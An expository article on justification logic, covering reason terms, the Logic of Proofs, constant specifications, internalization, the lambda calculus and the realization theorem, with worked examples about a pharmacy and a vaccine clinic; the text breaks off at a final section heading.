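# Explicit reasons in justification logic and the tracing of AI derivations

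## What does it mean to put a reason into a logical formula?

Justification logic is a family of formal logics in which formulas stand for statements and terms stand for reasons. Its characteristic formula is t:F, read "t is a reason for F". Older logics of knowledge can express that F is known, but not the reason it is known. Justification logic grew out of work on mathematical proofs in the 1990s, in which t is a proof of F. Later authors let t stand for other kinds of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) gives the example of the books and photographs from which someone knows that Abraham Lincoln was tall.

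Terms for the premises' reasons combine into a term for the conclusion's reason, so the finished term can record how someone got from the premises to the conclusion. People who check mathematical proofs want to know how exact that record is. People who work with AI systems have the same question about a model's stated reasons, because a language model can write out reasons for an answer that it reached in some other way.

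### A derivation in five lines

Suppose someone wants to know whether the pharmacy is open. The calendar shows that today is Sunday, and a sign on the pharmacy's door reads "closed on Sundays and public holidays". Write F for "today is Sunday", H for "today is a public holiday" and G for "the pharmacy is closed". The argument runs:

1. F (premise, from the calendar)
2. F→(F∨H) (axiom)
3. F∨H (from 1 and 2)
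4. (F∨H)→G (premise, from the sign)
5. G (from 3 and 4)

The arrow is implication, "if … then …", and ∨ means "or". In classical logic, F→G is false only when F is true and G is false. Line 2 is an axiom, a formula assumed without proof. "If it is raining, then it is raining or snowing" has the same shape. Infinitely many formulas fit this pattern, so logicians write A→(A∨B) once, as an axiom scheme, and count every formula that fits it as an axiom. Fitting (2018), in *What Are Justification Logics?*, warns that the laws listed there are "axiom schemes, not particular axioms". The distinction matters here because a single name can serve as the reason for every instance of a scheme.

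Lines 3 and 5 come from modus ponens, the rule for inferring G from F and F→G. A derivation is a sequence or tree of such steps leading from premises and axioms to a conclusion. If it uses no premises, its conclusion is a theorem.

### What the box leaves out

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief that Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka began in the 1950s and 1960s, writes □F for "it is known that F". The box is a modal operator: it goes in front of a formula and makes a new formula, whose truth depends on more than whether F happens to be true. Its basic law is the distribution axiom:

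□(F→G)→(□F→□G)

Someone who knows F and knows that F implies G also knows G. This axiom is modus ponens applied to knowledge. In the pharmacy example, applying the axiom twice to □F and the boxed versions of lines 2 and 4 yields □G.

The formula □G now expresses only that the person knows G, without the reason. It would also be true of someone who never saw the sign but rattled the door handle. The usual semantics doesn't supply the reason either. On Hintikka's account, a person knows X in a given situation if X is true in every situation that the person cannot tell apart from it, and this condition doesn't mention evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrast in terms of quantifiers, where the box involves "for all situations" and a justification involves "there exists a reason". Of the three parts of Plato's formula of knowledge as justified true belief, epistemic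 logic represents truth and belief but not justification.

The equation 0=0 and Fermat's Last Theorem are both provable, so both are true in every situation. On Hintikka's semantics, anyone who knows the first therefore knows the second. But a proof of 0=0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a notation that refers to the proof can distinguish the two.

### Terms and formulas

Justification logic puts a term where the box was. Let x be the calendar, y the sign, and a the reason for the axiom on line 2. The starting points are then x:F, a:(F→(F∨H)) and y:((F∨H)→G), and the conclusion is

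[y·(a·x)]:G

The dot stands for application, which combines a reason for an implication with a reason for its "if" part. Read from the inside out, the term shows the steps of the derivation in order. The axiom is applied to the calendar, and then the sign is applied to the result. The person who rattled the handle has some other reason z, so z:G is a different formula from the one above, although □G represents both.

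The letters x, y and z are variables, which stand for unspecified reasons. The derivation is the same whether x is a calendar or a newspaper, and the same term shows how to build a reason for G from whatever reasons replace x and y. The letter a is a constant, which stands for a reason that the logic does not analyse further, normally a reason for an axiom. A separate list, the constant specification, specifies which constants justify which axioms.

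The whole language takes two lines. Here "::=" means "has one of the forms", t is any term, c any constant and p any atomic statement:

t ::= x | c | (t·t) | (t+t) | !t

F ::= p | ⊥ | (F→F) | t:F

The symbol ⊥ stands for a statement that is always false, and "not F" (written ¬F) abbreviates F→⊥. "And" and "or" can be defined from → and ⊥. Terms have two operations besides application. The sum s+t combines two reasons without showing which of them supports the conclusion, and the proof checker !t turns a reason t for F into a reason for the statement t:F. The colon binds more tightly than the arrow, so t:F→G means (t:F)→G.

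Since t:F is itself a formula, it can be part of a larger formula. For example, !x:(x:F) means that !x is a reason for taking x to be a reason for F. Terms never contain formulas, however, so neither F nor G occurs in y·(a·x).

A slightly bigger case shows what the extra notation buys. Epistemic logic has the theorem □A∧□B→□(A∧B): someone who knows A and knows B knows "A and B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some More Technical Matters* sets beside it the explicit version

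x:A∧y:B→[(c·x)·y]:(A∧B)

where c is a constant for the axiom A→(B→(A∧B)). The first formula has three identical boxes. In the second there are two inputs, x and y, and an output built from them, so one can see where the new knowledge comes from and which axiom it needed.

Justification logic gives laws for "is a reason for" without analysing what the phrase means, much as Boolean logic does for "or". It therefore doesn't explain what makes a reason good. If the reason is a calendar, for example, the notation can't determine whether the calendar is this year's.

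### From Gödel's box to Artemov's terms

The idea of treating proofs as objects that can be combined comes from intuitionism, the view of mathematics founded by L. E. J. Brouwer, on which a statement is true when there is a proof of it. Arend Heyting proposed axioms for intuitionistic logic in 1930, and over the next few years he and Andrei Kolmogorov described what a proof of a compound statement consists of. A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B, and a proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of the two. A proof of A→B is a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and ⊥ has no proof. These conditions do not explain the word "proof" itself. Artemov (2007) observes in *On Two Models of Provability* that it makes little sense to read it as "proof in intuitionistic logic", since that is what the conditions are meant to specify.

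Kurt Gödel tried in 1933 to explain intuitionistic logic through ordinary, classical provability. He read □F as "F is provable" and gave the box these laws:

- the distribution axiom;
- □F→F: whatever is provable is true;
- □F→□□F: if F has a proof, one can check it, and the check is a proof that F is provable;
- necessitation: if F is a theorem, so is □F.

The modal logic S4 consists of classical logic and these principles. Putting a box in front of every part of an intuitionistic formula translates it into S4, so (A∧B)→A becomes □(□(□A∧□B)→□A). Gödel showed that this translation turns intuitionistic theorems into theorems of S4, and J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski later proved that no other formulas become theorems of S4 this way.

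The formula □F cannot mean that F is provable in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel himself saw this, and Studer's *Justification Logic* derives the contradiction in a few steps. Substituting ⊥ for F in the second law gives □⊥→⊥, which is the same as ¬□⊥. By necessitation, □¬□⊥ is a theorem too. If □ means provability in the system, then ¬□⊥ means that the system is consistent, because it does not prove a falsehood, and □¬□⊥ means that the system proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic.

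Artemov (1998), in *Explicit Provability*, traces the problem to the words "there is". "F is provable" means that there is a number that encodes a proof of F. But the axioms of arithmetic also have unintended models, which contain extra "nonstandard" numbers. In such a model, one of these numbers can meet the definition of a code for a proof of F even though no real derivation of F exists. So within arithmetic, F does not in general follow from "there is a proof of F".

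The difficulty disappears with a particular proof t, because we can compute whether t is a proof of F. If t is a proof of F, the system proves F, and so it proves t:F→F. If it is not, the system can verify that t:F is false, and so it again proves t:F→F.

Gödel suggested this format, "t is a proof of F", in a lecture in Vienna in 1938. He sketched operations much like application and the proof checker but gave no complete set of principles, and the lecture remained unpublished until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had found the idea independently. He presented the Logic of Proofs, LP, in Amsterdam and Münster in 1994 and published full proofs of the main theorems in a technical report the following year. LP includes an operation missing from Gödel's sketch, the sum, which it needs to cover all of S4. LP completed the chain from intuitionistic logic to arithmetic. Intuitionistic logic translates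 into S4, the realization theorem takes S4 into LP by replacing the boxes with terms, and those terms stand for actual proofs in arithmetic.

Little in these laws is specific to mathematics. Fitting's *A logic of explicit knowledge* gave LP a semantics that makes it a logic of knowledge with explicit reasons, and argued that it applies well beyond arithmetic. Artemov and Nogina (2005), in *From Logic of Proofs to Evidence-Based Logics of Knowledge*, combined "t is evidence for F" and the ordinary "agent i knows F" in one system. The name "justification logic" dates from a 2008 paper by Artemov, and the first two books on the subject appeared in 2019. The language is still changing. For instance, *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (2026) drops constants and sums and builds reasons from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions.

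### Four systems

The move out of mathematics has a price. A correct proof guarantees its conclusion, and a calendar does not. Logicians therefore work with several systems, which differ in what they assume about reasons. Each has a counterpart among the familiar modal logics:

| System | Modal counterpart | Laws for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| J | K | the laws of application and sum |
| JT | T | those of J, and t:F→F |
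| J4 | K4 | those of J, and t:F→!t:(t:F) |
| LP | S4 | those of J, and both added laws |

The operation "!" is not needed in J and JT, so their terms omit it. LP would be called JT4 if it followed the pattern of the other names, but it came first and kept its old name. The word "counterpart" covers two directions. In the first, which is easy to verify, replacing every term in a theorem of the left-hand system with a box gives a theorem of its modal partner. The other direction is the realization theorem, which is much harder to prove.

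### Finding and checking

Computational complexity theory studies how much work it takes to find or check a reason. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is fitting 300 exams into 20 time slots so that no student has two at once. One can check a finished timetable student by student, but finding one may mean searching through an astronomical number of arrangements, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it quickly, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. The timetable problem is NP-complete, and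 so is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula of a certain simple shape true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than most theorists had thought possible, but its running time is still far from polynomial, and Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it does not speed up NP problems in general. Whether P and NP are the same class has been an open question since 1971, and most researchers believe that they differ. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, names a schedule, a route and a proof as things that can be hard to find but quick to check.

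## How are reasons combined, and what does a finished reason record?

The dot, the plus sign and the exclamation mark each obey a law. The law of application is

s:(F→G)→(t:F→[s·t]:G)

If s is a reason for an implication and t is a reason for its "if" part, then s·t is a reason for its "then" part. Replacing each term with a box turns this law into the distribution axiom of epistemic logic. The reason for the implication must be on the left. In the pharmacy example, a·x is a reason for F∨H. The term x·a is also well formed, but the calendar, x, isn't a reason for any implication whose "if" part a supports, so no law makes x·a a reason for anything.

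One reason can support several statements. Applying a reason y to a reason x gives the reason y·x, which supports the consequent of every implication that y supports and whose antecedent x supports. For example, if y is a reason for both A→B and A→D, and x is a reason for A, then y·x is a reason for both B and D.

Sum has a law for each side:

s:F→[s+t]:F

t:F→[s+t]:F

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s and t in the sum s+t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If either volume contains enough evidence for F, so does the pair, even if the other volume is irrelevant to F. In the system J, the other volume may even support ¬F, in which case s+t is a reason for both F and ¬F. Given s:(F→G) and t:F, the sum s+t is a reason for both F→G and F, but deriving G takes an application such as s·t.

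Logicians use sum when one of two reasons works and it is open which. Let b be a constant for B→(A∨B), alongside the constant a for A→(A∨B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives

x:A∨y:B→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B)

If x is a reason for A, then a·x is a reason for A∨B, and if y is a reason for B, then b·y is also a reason for A∨B. Only the sum a·x + b·y is a reason for A∨B in both cases, and someone who sees only the sum cannot tell which case held.

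Sum makes sense only if one proof can have several conclusions, since s:F and t:G together make s+t a proof of both F and G. Artemov's *Unified Semantics for Modality and λ-terms via Proof Polynomials* (1998) treats this as mostly bookkeeping, since a written proof can be counted as a proof of its last line only or of every line in it. The logic in *The single-conclusion proof logic and inference rules specification* (2001) allows each proof only one conclusion, so it has application and the proof checker but no sum.

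The law of the proof checker is

t:F→!t:(t:F)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of !t are a referee's report that certifies a proof and the output of a program that has verified a proof. Repeating the step gives !!t, which is a reason for !t:(t:F).

All three operations correspond to something a computer can do with real proofs. Artemov reads a term as a number that encodes a derivation in Peano arithmetic, and t:F as "derivation t proves F". To compute s·t, a program finds every implication in s where t proves the "if" part, and writes a derivation of all the "then" parts. For s+t, it puts the two derivations one after the other. For !t, it writes a proof that t proves each of its conclusions, which is possible because a derivation has only finitely many conclusions.

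An operation for the negative case fails at this point. In 2006 Pacuit and Rubtsova considered a term ?t that would be a reason for ¬t:F whenever t is not a reason for F. For any proof t, there are infinitely many formulas that t does not prove, so ?t would have to be a single proof of infinitely many statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such proof exists, although logics with "?" remain useful for reasons other than proofs.

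Application, sum and the proof checker are enough to express every operation on proofs that a propositional modal language can specify and that doesn't depend on the choice of proof system. In *Operations on proofs that can be specified by means of modal logic*, Artemov reduces each such operation to a term built from variables and constants with these three.

### Which axioms does the reasoner accept?

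An axiom can enter a term only if the constant specification pairs it with a constant. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) notes that in justification logic the same axioms give many logics, one for each constant specification, whereas a set of axioms traditionally determines one logic.

Choosing a specification means choosing which axioms the reasoner accepts as justified. If the specification is empty, no formula t:F is provable, and the reasoner is a complete sceptic. The sceptic can still reason from premises, and classical logic still proves F→(F∨H). But the sceptic has no reason a for that formula, so the pharmacy derivation never produces a reason for F∨H.

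These are the kinds that matter most:

| Constant specification | Condition |
|---|---|
| Empty | No axiom has a constant |
| Finite | The list has finitely many entries |
| Axiomatically appropriate | Every axiom has at least one constant |
| Total | Every constant justifies every axiom |
| Schematic | Each constant justifies all instances of certain axiom schemes (possibly none) and nothing else |
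| Schematically injective | Schematic, and each constant justifies at most one scheme |

A specification can be of several kinds at once. For example, a total specification is always axiomatically appropriate. A finite specification is enough for any single derivation, because a derivation uses only finitely many constants.

*Lower Complexity Bounds in Justification Logic* (Buss and Kuznets, 2011) relies on the schematically injective kind of specification, which is also the most informative for tracing a derivation. Under it, the constant a identifies the scheme A→(A∨B). Under the total specification, a could stand for any axiom, so finding a in a term shows only that the derivation used an axiom there. Even a schematically injective specification doesn't show which instance of the scheme the derivation used. Artemov considers a stricter rule, under which a constant may stand for only one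 instance of an axiom scheme within a given derivation. LP keeps its main properties under this rule, but derivations need a great many constants.

A reasoner can also have a reason for accepting an entry in the constant specification. In LP, if c:A is an entry, then !c is a reason for c:A. In J and JT, which lack "!", the specification can also contain d:(c:A), e:(d:(c:A)), and so on, where d and e are further constants.

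### From three premises to a conclusion

A clinic keeps its vaccine in a freezer. Write A for "the freezer was too warm last night", B for "the vaccine has spoiled" and C for "today's appointments are off". Let x be the freezer's temperature log, y the manufacturer's leaflet and z the clinic's rules. The derivation runs:

1. x:A (premise, from the log)
2. y:(A→B) (premise, from the leaflet)
3. z:(B→C) (premise, from the rules)
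4. y:(A→B)→(x:A→[y·x]:B) (law of application)
5. [y·x]:B (from 4, 2 and 1, using modus ponens twice)
6. z:(B→C)→([y·x]:B→[z·(y·x)]:C) (law of application)
7. [z·(y·x)]:C (from 6, 3 and 5, using modus ponens twice)

No constant occurs in it, so even the sceptic can follow it to the end. As a tree, the finished term looks like this:

```
      ·
     / \
    z   ·
       / \
      y   x
```

Each letter at the end of a branch is a premise. Each dot is one use of modus ponens in the argument about the clinic, with the reason for the implication to the left of the dot.

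A reader can reconstruct the whole argument by starting at the bottom and writing each premise's formula next to its letter. The lower dot combines A→B with A to give B, and the upper dot combines B→C with B to give C. The reconstruction includes the formula B, which the term doesn't contain.

This depends on knowing which formula goes with which letter. Someone who has only the term and the conclusion C can work out that x is a reason for some statement P, y for P→Q and z for Q→C, but P and Q could be any statements.

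### Two reasons for one conclusion

The clinic's receptionist might phone to cancel. If w is the phone call, then w:C, and w has nothing in common with z·(y·x).

Reasons can also differ when they start from the same premises. Someone might first work out from the leaflet and the rules that a warm freezer means no appointments, which is A→C, and then apply this to the log. That route needs two axiom schemes, with a constant for each:

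c₁:(P→(Q→P))

c₂:((P→(Q→R))→((P→Q)→(P→R)))

The reason then grows in four steps:

| Term | Reason for |
|---|---|
| c₁·z | A→(B→C) |
| c₂·(c₁·z) | (A→B)→(A→C) |
| (c₂·(c₁·z))·y | A→C |
| ((c₂·(c₁·z))·y)·x | C |

The last term and z·(y·x) are both reasons for C, and both depend on the log, the leaflet and the rules. They still count as different reasons because no law of justification logic equates them.

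Whether a belief counts as knowledge can depend on which reason supports it. In an example from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, a driver passes through a neighbourhood full of fake barns, none of them red, and sees a real red barn. Let u be its barn-like look, a reason to believe that it is a barn, and let v be its red-barn look, a reason to believe that it is a barn and red. With a constant d for the axiom (A∧B)→A, the term d·v is another reason to believe that it is a barn. A fake barn could have produced u, but not v. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts the belief as knowledge when it rests on d·v and as mere belief when it rests on u, a distinction that a box cannot express because it does not record the reason.

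### Every theorem has a reason

The derivations so far began with reasons for the premises. A theorem has no premises, but we can construct a reason for it from its proof. This property is called internalization. If F is a theorem, then there is a term t such that t:F is also a theorem. Internalization holds whenever the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, meaning here that it provides reasons for all the axioms and for its own entries.

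The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation of F. Assume that every theorem with a shorter derivation has a term. The last line, F, can arise in three ways.

- F is an axiom. Then some constant c justifies it, and t is c.
- F is itself an entry c:A of the constant specification. In LP and J4, the law of the proof checker makes !c a reason for it. In J and JT, the specification contains a further constant for it.
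- F comes from X→F and X by modus ponens. Both have shorter derivations, so there are terms s and r such that s:(X→F) and r:X are theorems. By the law of application [s·r]:F is a theorem, so t is s·r.

The usual proof of A→A shows the construction at work. The last column gives the term for each line.

| Line | Formula | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→((A→A)→A) | c₁ |
| 2 | (A→((A→A)→A))→((A→(A→A))→(A→A)) | c₂ |
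| 3 | (A→(A→A))→(A→A) | c₂·c₁ |
| 4 | A→(A→A) | c₁ |
| 5 | A→A | (c₂·c₁)·c₁ |

Line 3 comes from lines 2 and 1, and line 5 from lines 3 and 4. The constant c₁ occurs twice in the final term, each time for a different instance of its scheme.

Buss and Kuznets state the stronger result that, given an axiomatically appropriate specification, every theorem has a term without variables or sums. The term needs no variables because a theorem has no premises, and it needs no sums because no case of the proof requires one.

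The same construction works for a derivation from premises, with a variable for each premise. Artemov calls the resulting term "nothing but a blueprint" of the derivation. Modal logic has to postulate the rule of necessitation, whereas justification logic proves the explicit version and supplies the term.

The induction fails in its first case if some axiom has no constant. One remedy is to add constants as the proof requires them. *On semantics of first-order justification logic with binding modalities* (2025) extends internalization to a logic with "for all" and "there is", and its version of the theorem provides a term and a possibly larger constant specification.

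### What the term keeps and what it drops

A finished term shows which premises the derivation used, which axioms it used (as far as the constants distinguish them), and which result went into which later step. It records even the steps needed for a trivial rewording. If x is a reason for P, it doesn't follow that x is a reason for P∧P. With the constant c for A→(B→(A∧B)), the reason for P∧P is (c·x)·x, which shows the extra steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme example of a conjunction of P with itself that has as many parts as there are elementary particles in the universe. A reasoner may accept P and never reach the end of that sentence. Reasons in this logic attach to sentences, so 0=0 and Fermat's Last Theorem can have different reasons.

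The term omits the intermediate formulas. The premises usually determine them, as they determined B in the clinic example, but not always. Suppose the log shows both that the freezer was too warm and that its door was open, and the leaflet states that either of these spoils the vaccine. Then x is a reason for two statements, y is a reason for two implications, and the same term y·x is a reason for B by two routes. *Referential logic of proofs* (Krupski, 2006) adds expressions such as "the formula which is proved by x", which can refer to the missing formula, to a logic in which each proof has just one conclusion.

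A sum such as a·x+b·y doesn't indicate whether the calendar-like reason x or the other reason y supported the conclusion, and one of the two may have contributed nothing.

A finished reason also doesn't record the order in which the steps were taken. A doctor might start by asking whether today's appointments are off, then look up the rules, check the leaflet and finally fetch the log. A nurse might start from the log and work forwards. Both end with z·(y·x). When two branches of a tree are independent, either could have come first.

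The term also leaves out abandoned attempts. If the nurse first suspected a power cut, spent an hour on the fuse box and found nothing, the fuse box doesn't appear in the finished reason. Nor does a line that someone derived correctly but never used. A mathematician who finds a proof at once and one who finds it after a year of failures can therefore arrive at the same term. Apart from the gaps above, the term fully records how the conclusion follows, but it contains almost nothing about how anyone found it.

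### Reasons and programs

Programmers use a very similar notation. In a typed programming language, every expression has a type, such as "number" or "text", and a function that turns numbers into text has the type number→text. Applying a function of type F→G to an input of type F gives an output of type G. This rule has the same form as the law of application. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, types are formulas and a program of type F is a proof of F.

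According to Artemov, the constants c₁ and c₂ behave like two functions in combinatory logic, a theory of functions without variables. These are k, which takes two inputs and returns the first, and s, which takes f, g and v and applies f(v) to g(v). Justification assertions correspond to typed combinatory logic when their terms use only the application operation and their formulas contain only letters and arrows.

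But one can run a program. Run the longer reason for C from the clinic example, reading c₂ as s and c₁ as k:

((c₂·(c₁·z))·y)·x

becomes ((c₁·z)·x)·(y·x) by the rule for s

becomes z·(y·x) by the rule for k

As programs, the two reasons for C give the same result, but justification logic has no rule that rewrites one into the other, so the detour stays on record. In *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus*, Ghilezan and Padhiar identify this as the recurring obstacle to connecting LP with programs, because LP lacks the notion of equality between terms that programs have. *Justification logic and type theory as formalizations of intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) translates justification terms into programs to extract what they compute.

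LP can express things that a plain type system cannot, such as the law t:F→F. In a simple typed language, "t has type F" is a statement about the program and not itself a type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programs under the Curry–Howard correspondence denote derivations in intuitionistic logic itself, so using them to explain what an intuitionistic proof is would be circular.

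### Discharging a hypothesis inside a term

Unlike LP, the lambda calculus can form the expression λx.t, which stands for the function that takes an input x and returns t. The logical counterpart is hypothetical reasoning, in which one supposes A, derives B, and concludes A→B. This conclusion no longer depends on the supposition, and logicians say that the hypothesis has been discharged. In the clinic example, λx.z·(y·x) is a program of type A→C. Here x is a placeholder for any reason for A and no longer refers to last night's log.

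LP can imitate λ-abstraction with constants. Artemov gives a step-by-step procedure that removes the λ. Applied to λx.z·(y·x), it produces a term with seven constants, although (c₂·(c₁·z))·y, which has only two, is also a reason for A→C. *Embedding of the Modal λ-Calculus into the Logic of Proofs* (Artemov, 2003) shows that a small fragment of LP is enough to embed the typed lambda calculus.

The procedure's most important limit concerns the proof checker. From x:A one gets !x:(x:A). If one could discharge x:A here, one would have a reason for A→x:A, which means that if A is true, then x is a reason for it. LP doesn't prove this, and it shouldn't, because the freezer may have been warm without the log showing it.

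In July 2026 Ghilezan and Padhiar put λ into the terms directly. Their logic keeps application, the proof checker and the law t:F→F, and adds

(x:A→t:B)→(λx.t):(A→B)

along with operations for pairs, which serve as proofs of "and". It has no constants and no sum. Every logical axiom gets a reason built from scratch: λx.λy.x for A→(B→A), for example, and λx.λy.⟨x,y⟩ for A→(B→(A∧B)), where ⟨x,y⟩ is the pair of x and y. So nobody has to declare in advance which axioms the reasoner accepts, and internalization holds all the same. The logic starts from the part of intuitionistic logic with "and" and "if … then"; Ghilezan and Padhiar leave "or" and ⊥ to later work.

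A drawback of the new law is that it makes A→x:A a theorem. By the law of the proof checker, x:A→!x:(x:A). The new law turns this into (λx.!x):(A→x:A), and A→x:A then follows by t:F→F. Ghilezan and Padhiar take this to mean that a variable can type any well-formed formula. They contrast their logic with systems that track the history of a computation and tie a variable to the way someone built the proof.

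This is a serious loss for anyone who wants to trace premises. Since x:A→A also holds, x:A and A are now equivalent for every variable x. If today is Sunday, the sign on the pharmacy's door is as much a reason for saying so as the calendar is.

Terms without free variables are also affected. Suppose A→B is a theorem. Then x:A gives A, A gives B, and B gives x:B, so x:A→x:B is a theorem, and the new law makes λx.x a reason for A→B. In the ordinary typed lambda calculus, λx.x is the program that returns its input unchanged. It has type A→A, but not (A∧B)→A, which requires a program that takes a pair and returns its first part. In the new logic, λx.x is a reason for every provable implication, including (A∧B)→A. Ghilezan and Padhiar prove that each typed program yields a matching justification assertion, but by this argument the converse fails. LP avoids the problem because A→x:A is not a theorem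 of LP, and its variables remain tied to the statements the premises assign to them.

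## Can reasons be recovered from reasoning that did not record them?

A derivation in modal logic records no reasons. For example, the theorem □A∨□B→□(A∨B) of K has three boxes but no justification terms. The realization theorem guarantees that suitable terms exist for all three boxes.

The opposite direction, from terms to boxes, is easy. Replacing each term in a formula with a box gives what logicians call the formula's forgetful projection. To show that theorems project to theorems of K, one only has to check the laws of application and sum and the constant specification. The application law becomes the distribution axiom, the sum laws become □F→□F, and an entry c:A becomes □A, which is a theorem of K by necessitation.

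Putting terms back takes more care because most choices fail. Both x:A→x:A and x:A→y:A project to the theorem □A→□A, but only x:A→x:A is a theorem of J. If the calendar shows that today is Sunday, it doesn't follow that the sign on the door shows it too. By the realization theorem, every theorem of K has at least one choice of terms that gives a theorem of J. Artemov first proved this result for S4 and LP, and it also holds for T with JT and for K4 with J4. Internalization puts one new term in front of a whole theorem. Realization goes further by replacing the boxes inside the theorem with terms that fit together.

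### Inputs and outputs

The usual algorithm first sorts the boxes by polarity, which Gass and Studer (2019) define in *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic* as follows. The whole formula is positive. In an implication B→C, C has the same polarity as the implication and B has the opposite polarity. Boxes, "and" and "or" leave the polarity of their parts unchanged. In □A∨□B→□(A∨B), the boxes on the left are therefore negative and the box on the right is positive.

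A negative box stands for a reason that someone supplies, and a positive box for a reason that one has to construct. □A→□B means "if there is a reason for A, then there is a reason for B". Its explicit version is x:A→t(x):B, where t(x) is a term, which may contain x, for constructing a reason for B from any reason x for A. Logicians know this technique from Thoralf Skolem, who replaced "there exists" with functions. It also works for ¬□A, "there is no reason for A". Since ¬□A abbreviates □A→⊥, its box is negative, and its explicit version is ¬x:A, where x stands for any reason.

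A realization is normal if it replaces each negative box with a distinct variable. *A Second GL Justification Logic* (Fitting, 2020) treats these variables as reasons supplied from outside and the other terms as computed from them.

### Writing terms beside a modal derivation

Sometimes one can simply go down a modal derivation and write a term for each box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a theorem of S4, with a and b as constants for the two axioms about "or":

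| S4 | LP |
|---|---|
| □A→(□A∨B) | x:A→(x:A∨B) |
| □(□A→(□A∨B)) | a:(x:A→(x:A∨B)) |
| □□A→□(□A∨B) | !x:(x:A)→[a·!x]:(x:A∨B) |
| □A→□□A | x:A→!x:(x:A) |
| □A→□(□A∨B) | x:A→[a·!x]:(x:A∨B) |
| □B→□(□A∨B) | y:B→[b·y]:(x:A∨B) |
| (□A∨□B)→□(□A∨B) | (x:A∨y:B)→[a·!x+b·y]:(x:A∨B) |

The last line of the S4 column follows directly from the two lines above it, because both end in □(□A∨B). In the LP column, the corresponding two lines end in different formulas, one with the term a·!x and the other with b·y. The LP derivation needs four extra steps, which the table omits, to replace both terms with their sum, a·!x+b·y.

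This method can fail at modus ponens. Suppose a derivation infers Y from X→Y and X, and X contains boxes. After terms replace the boxes, the two copies of X must match exactly. But X is negative in X→Y, so a box that is an input in one copy is an output in the other. Making the copies match requires substituting terms from each derivation into the other, and these substitutions can be circular.

The syntactic algorithm avoids the problem by starting from a derivation in the sequent calculus, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. A line Γ⇒Δ, called a sequent, means that if all the formulas in Γ hold, then at least one formula in Δ holds. Most rules only build larger formulas from smaller ones. The exception is the cut rule, which corresponds to modus ponens and uses a formula as a lemma before dropping it. Every theorem of K and S4 has a derivation without cuts, in which each formula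 is part of a formula in the last line. One can trace any box in such a derivation to exactly one box in the last line, and its polarity stays the same throughout.

### The algorithm on a small example

Here is a cut-free derivation of the theorem about "A or B", leaving out the purely propositional steps at the top and bottom:

| Stage | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boxes enter | A ⇒ A∨B | B ⇒ A∨B |
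| After the boxes enter | □A ⇒ □(A∨B) | □B ⇒ □(A∨B) |

The two branches then join in the last line, which is □A∨□B ⇒ □(A∨B).

The boxes enter through K's box rule, which takes C₁,…,Cₙ⇒D to □C₁,…,□Cₙ⇒□D. The algorithm then proceeds in four steps.

1. Group the boxes into families. Boxes belong to the same family if they lead down to the same box in the last line. There are three families here, and the one in front of A∨B has a copy in each branch.
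2. Give each negative family its own variable: x for the box in front of A, and y for the box in front of B.
3. Build a term wherever the box rule introduces a positive box. With the constants a and b for the two axioms about "or", the term is a·x in the left branch and b·y in the right branch. When the sequent above the rule is not an axiom, internalization supplies the term for it.
4. Merge the branches. The two copies of the positive box become one box in the last line, so they need a common term. The algorithm uses the sum a·x+b·y.

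The result is (x:A∨y:B)→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B).

Every normal realization of this theorem must use sum. Application and the proof checker yield a reason only if every part of the term is a reason for something. So if x supports A and y supports nothing, a sum-free term that contains y supports nothing. Likewise, if y supports B and x supports nothing, a sum-free term that contains x supports nothing. The only formulas that a term with neither variable is guaranteed to support are theorems, and A∨B is not a theorem.

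Sum becomes avoidable if one gives up normality. Kuznets, in *A Note on the Use of Sum in the Logic of Proofs*, shows that LP can realize all of S4 without sum when every negative box gets the same variable, provided that A→(A∨B) and B→(A∨B) are axioms. With a constant c that justifies both axioms, the example becomes

(x:A∨x:B)→[c·x]:(A∨B)

This is shorter but worse for tracing, because the reasons for A and for B now share a name, and c doesn't show which axiom the derivation used. A schematically injective specification has no such constant. *Semirings of Evidence* (2023) adopts the sum-free method for a logic whose law of sum contains an "and", which rules out Artemov's way of merging terms.

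Larger derivations need two refinements. In S4, the sequent above the box rule already has boxes on its left, so the algorithm needs reasons for x:A and not just for A. The proof checker supplies them. The other complication is that one positive box can stand inside the formula behind another. The algorithm therefore fills each positive family with a sum of placeholder variables, one for each time the box rule introduces a member of the family, and replaces each placeholder once it has found the term. If the rule introduces the family N times, the finished term has the form

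s₁·t₁ + s₂·t₂ + … + s_N·t_N

where sᵢ comes from the derivation above the i-th use of the rule and tᵢ is a reason for the assumptions on the left of that sequent.

### Finding a term by search

Fitting later proved the realization theorem semantically, using models to show that a realization must exist. One can turn such a proof into a procedure by searching exhaustively, for example by listing the theorems of LP until one projects to the given theorem of S4. The search always ends, but the realization it finds is unrelated to any derivation someone gave of the S4 theorem. The syntactic algorithm at least builds its terms from such a derivation.

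Semantic proofs cover more modal logics than constructive ones. According to Fitting, every known constructive proof depends on a cut-free system, and for infinitely many modal logics the only known proof that a justification counterpart exists is semantic.

### How long the recovered terms are

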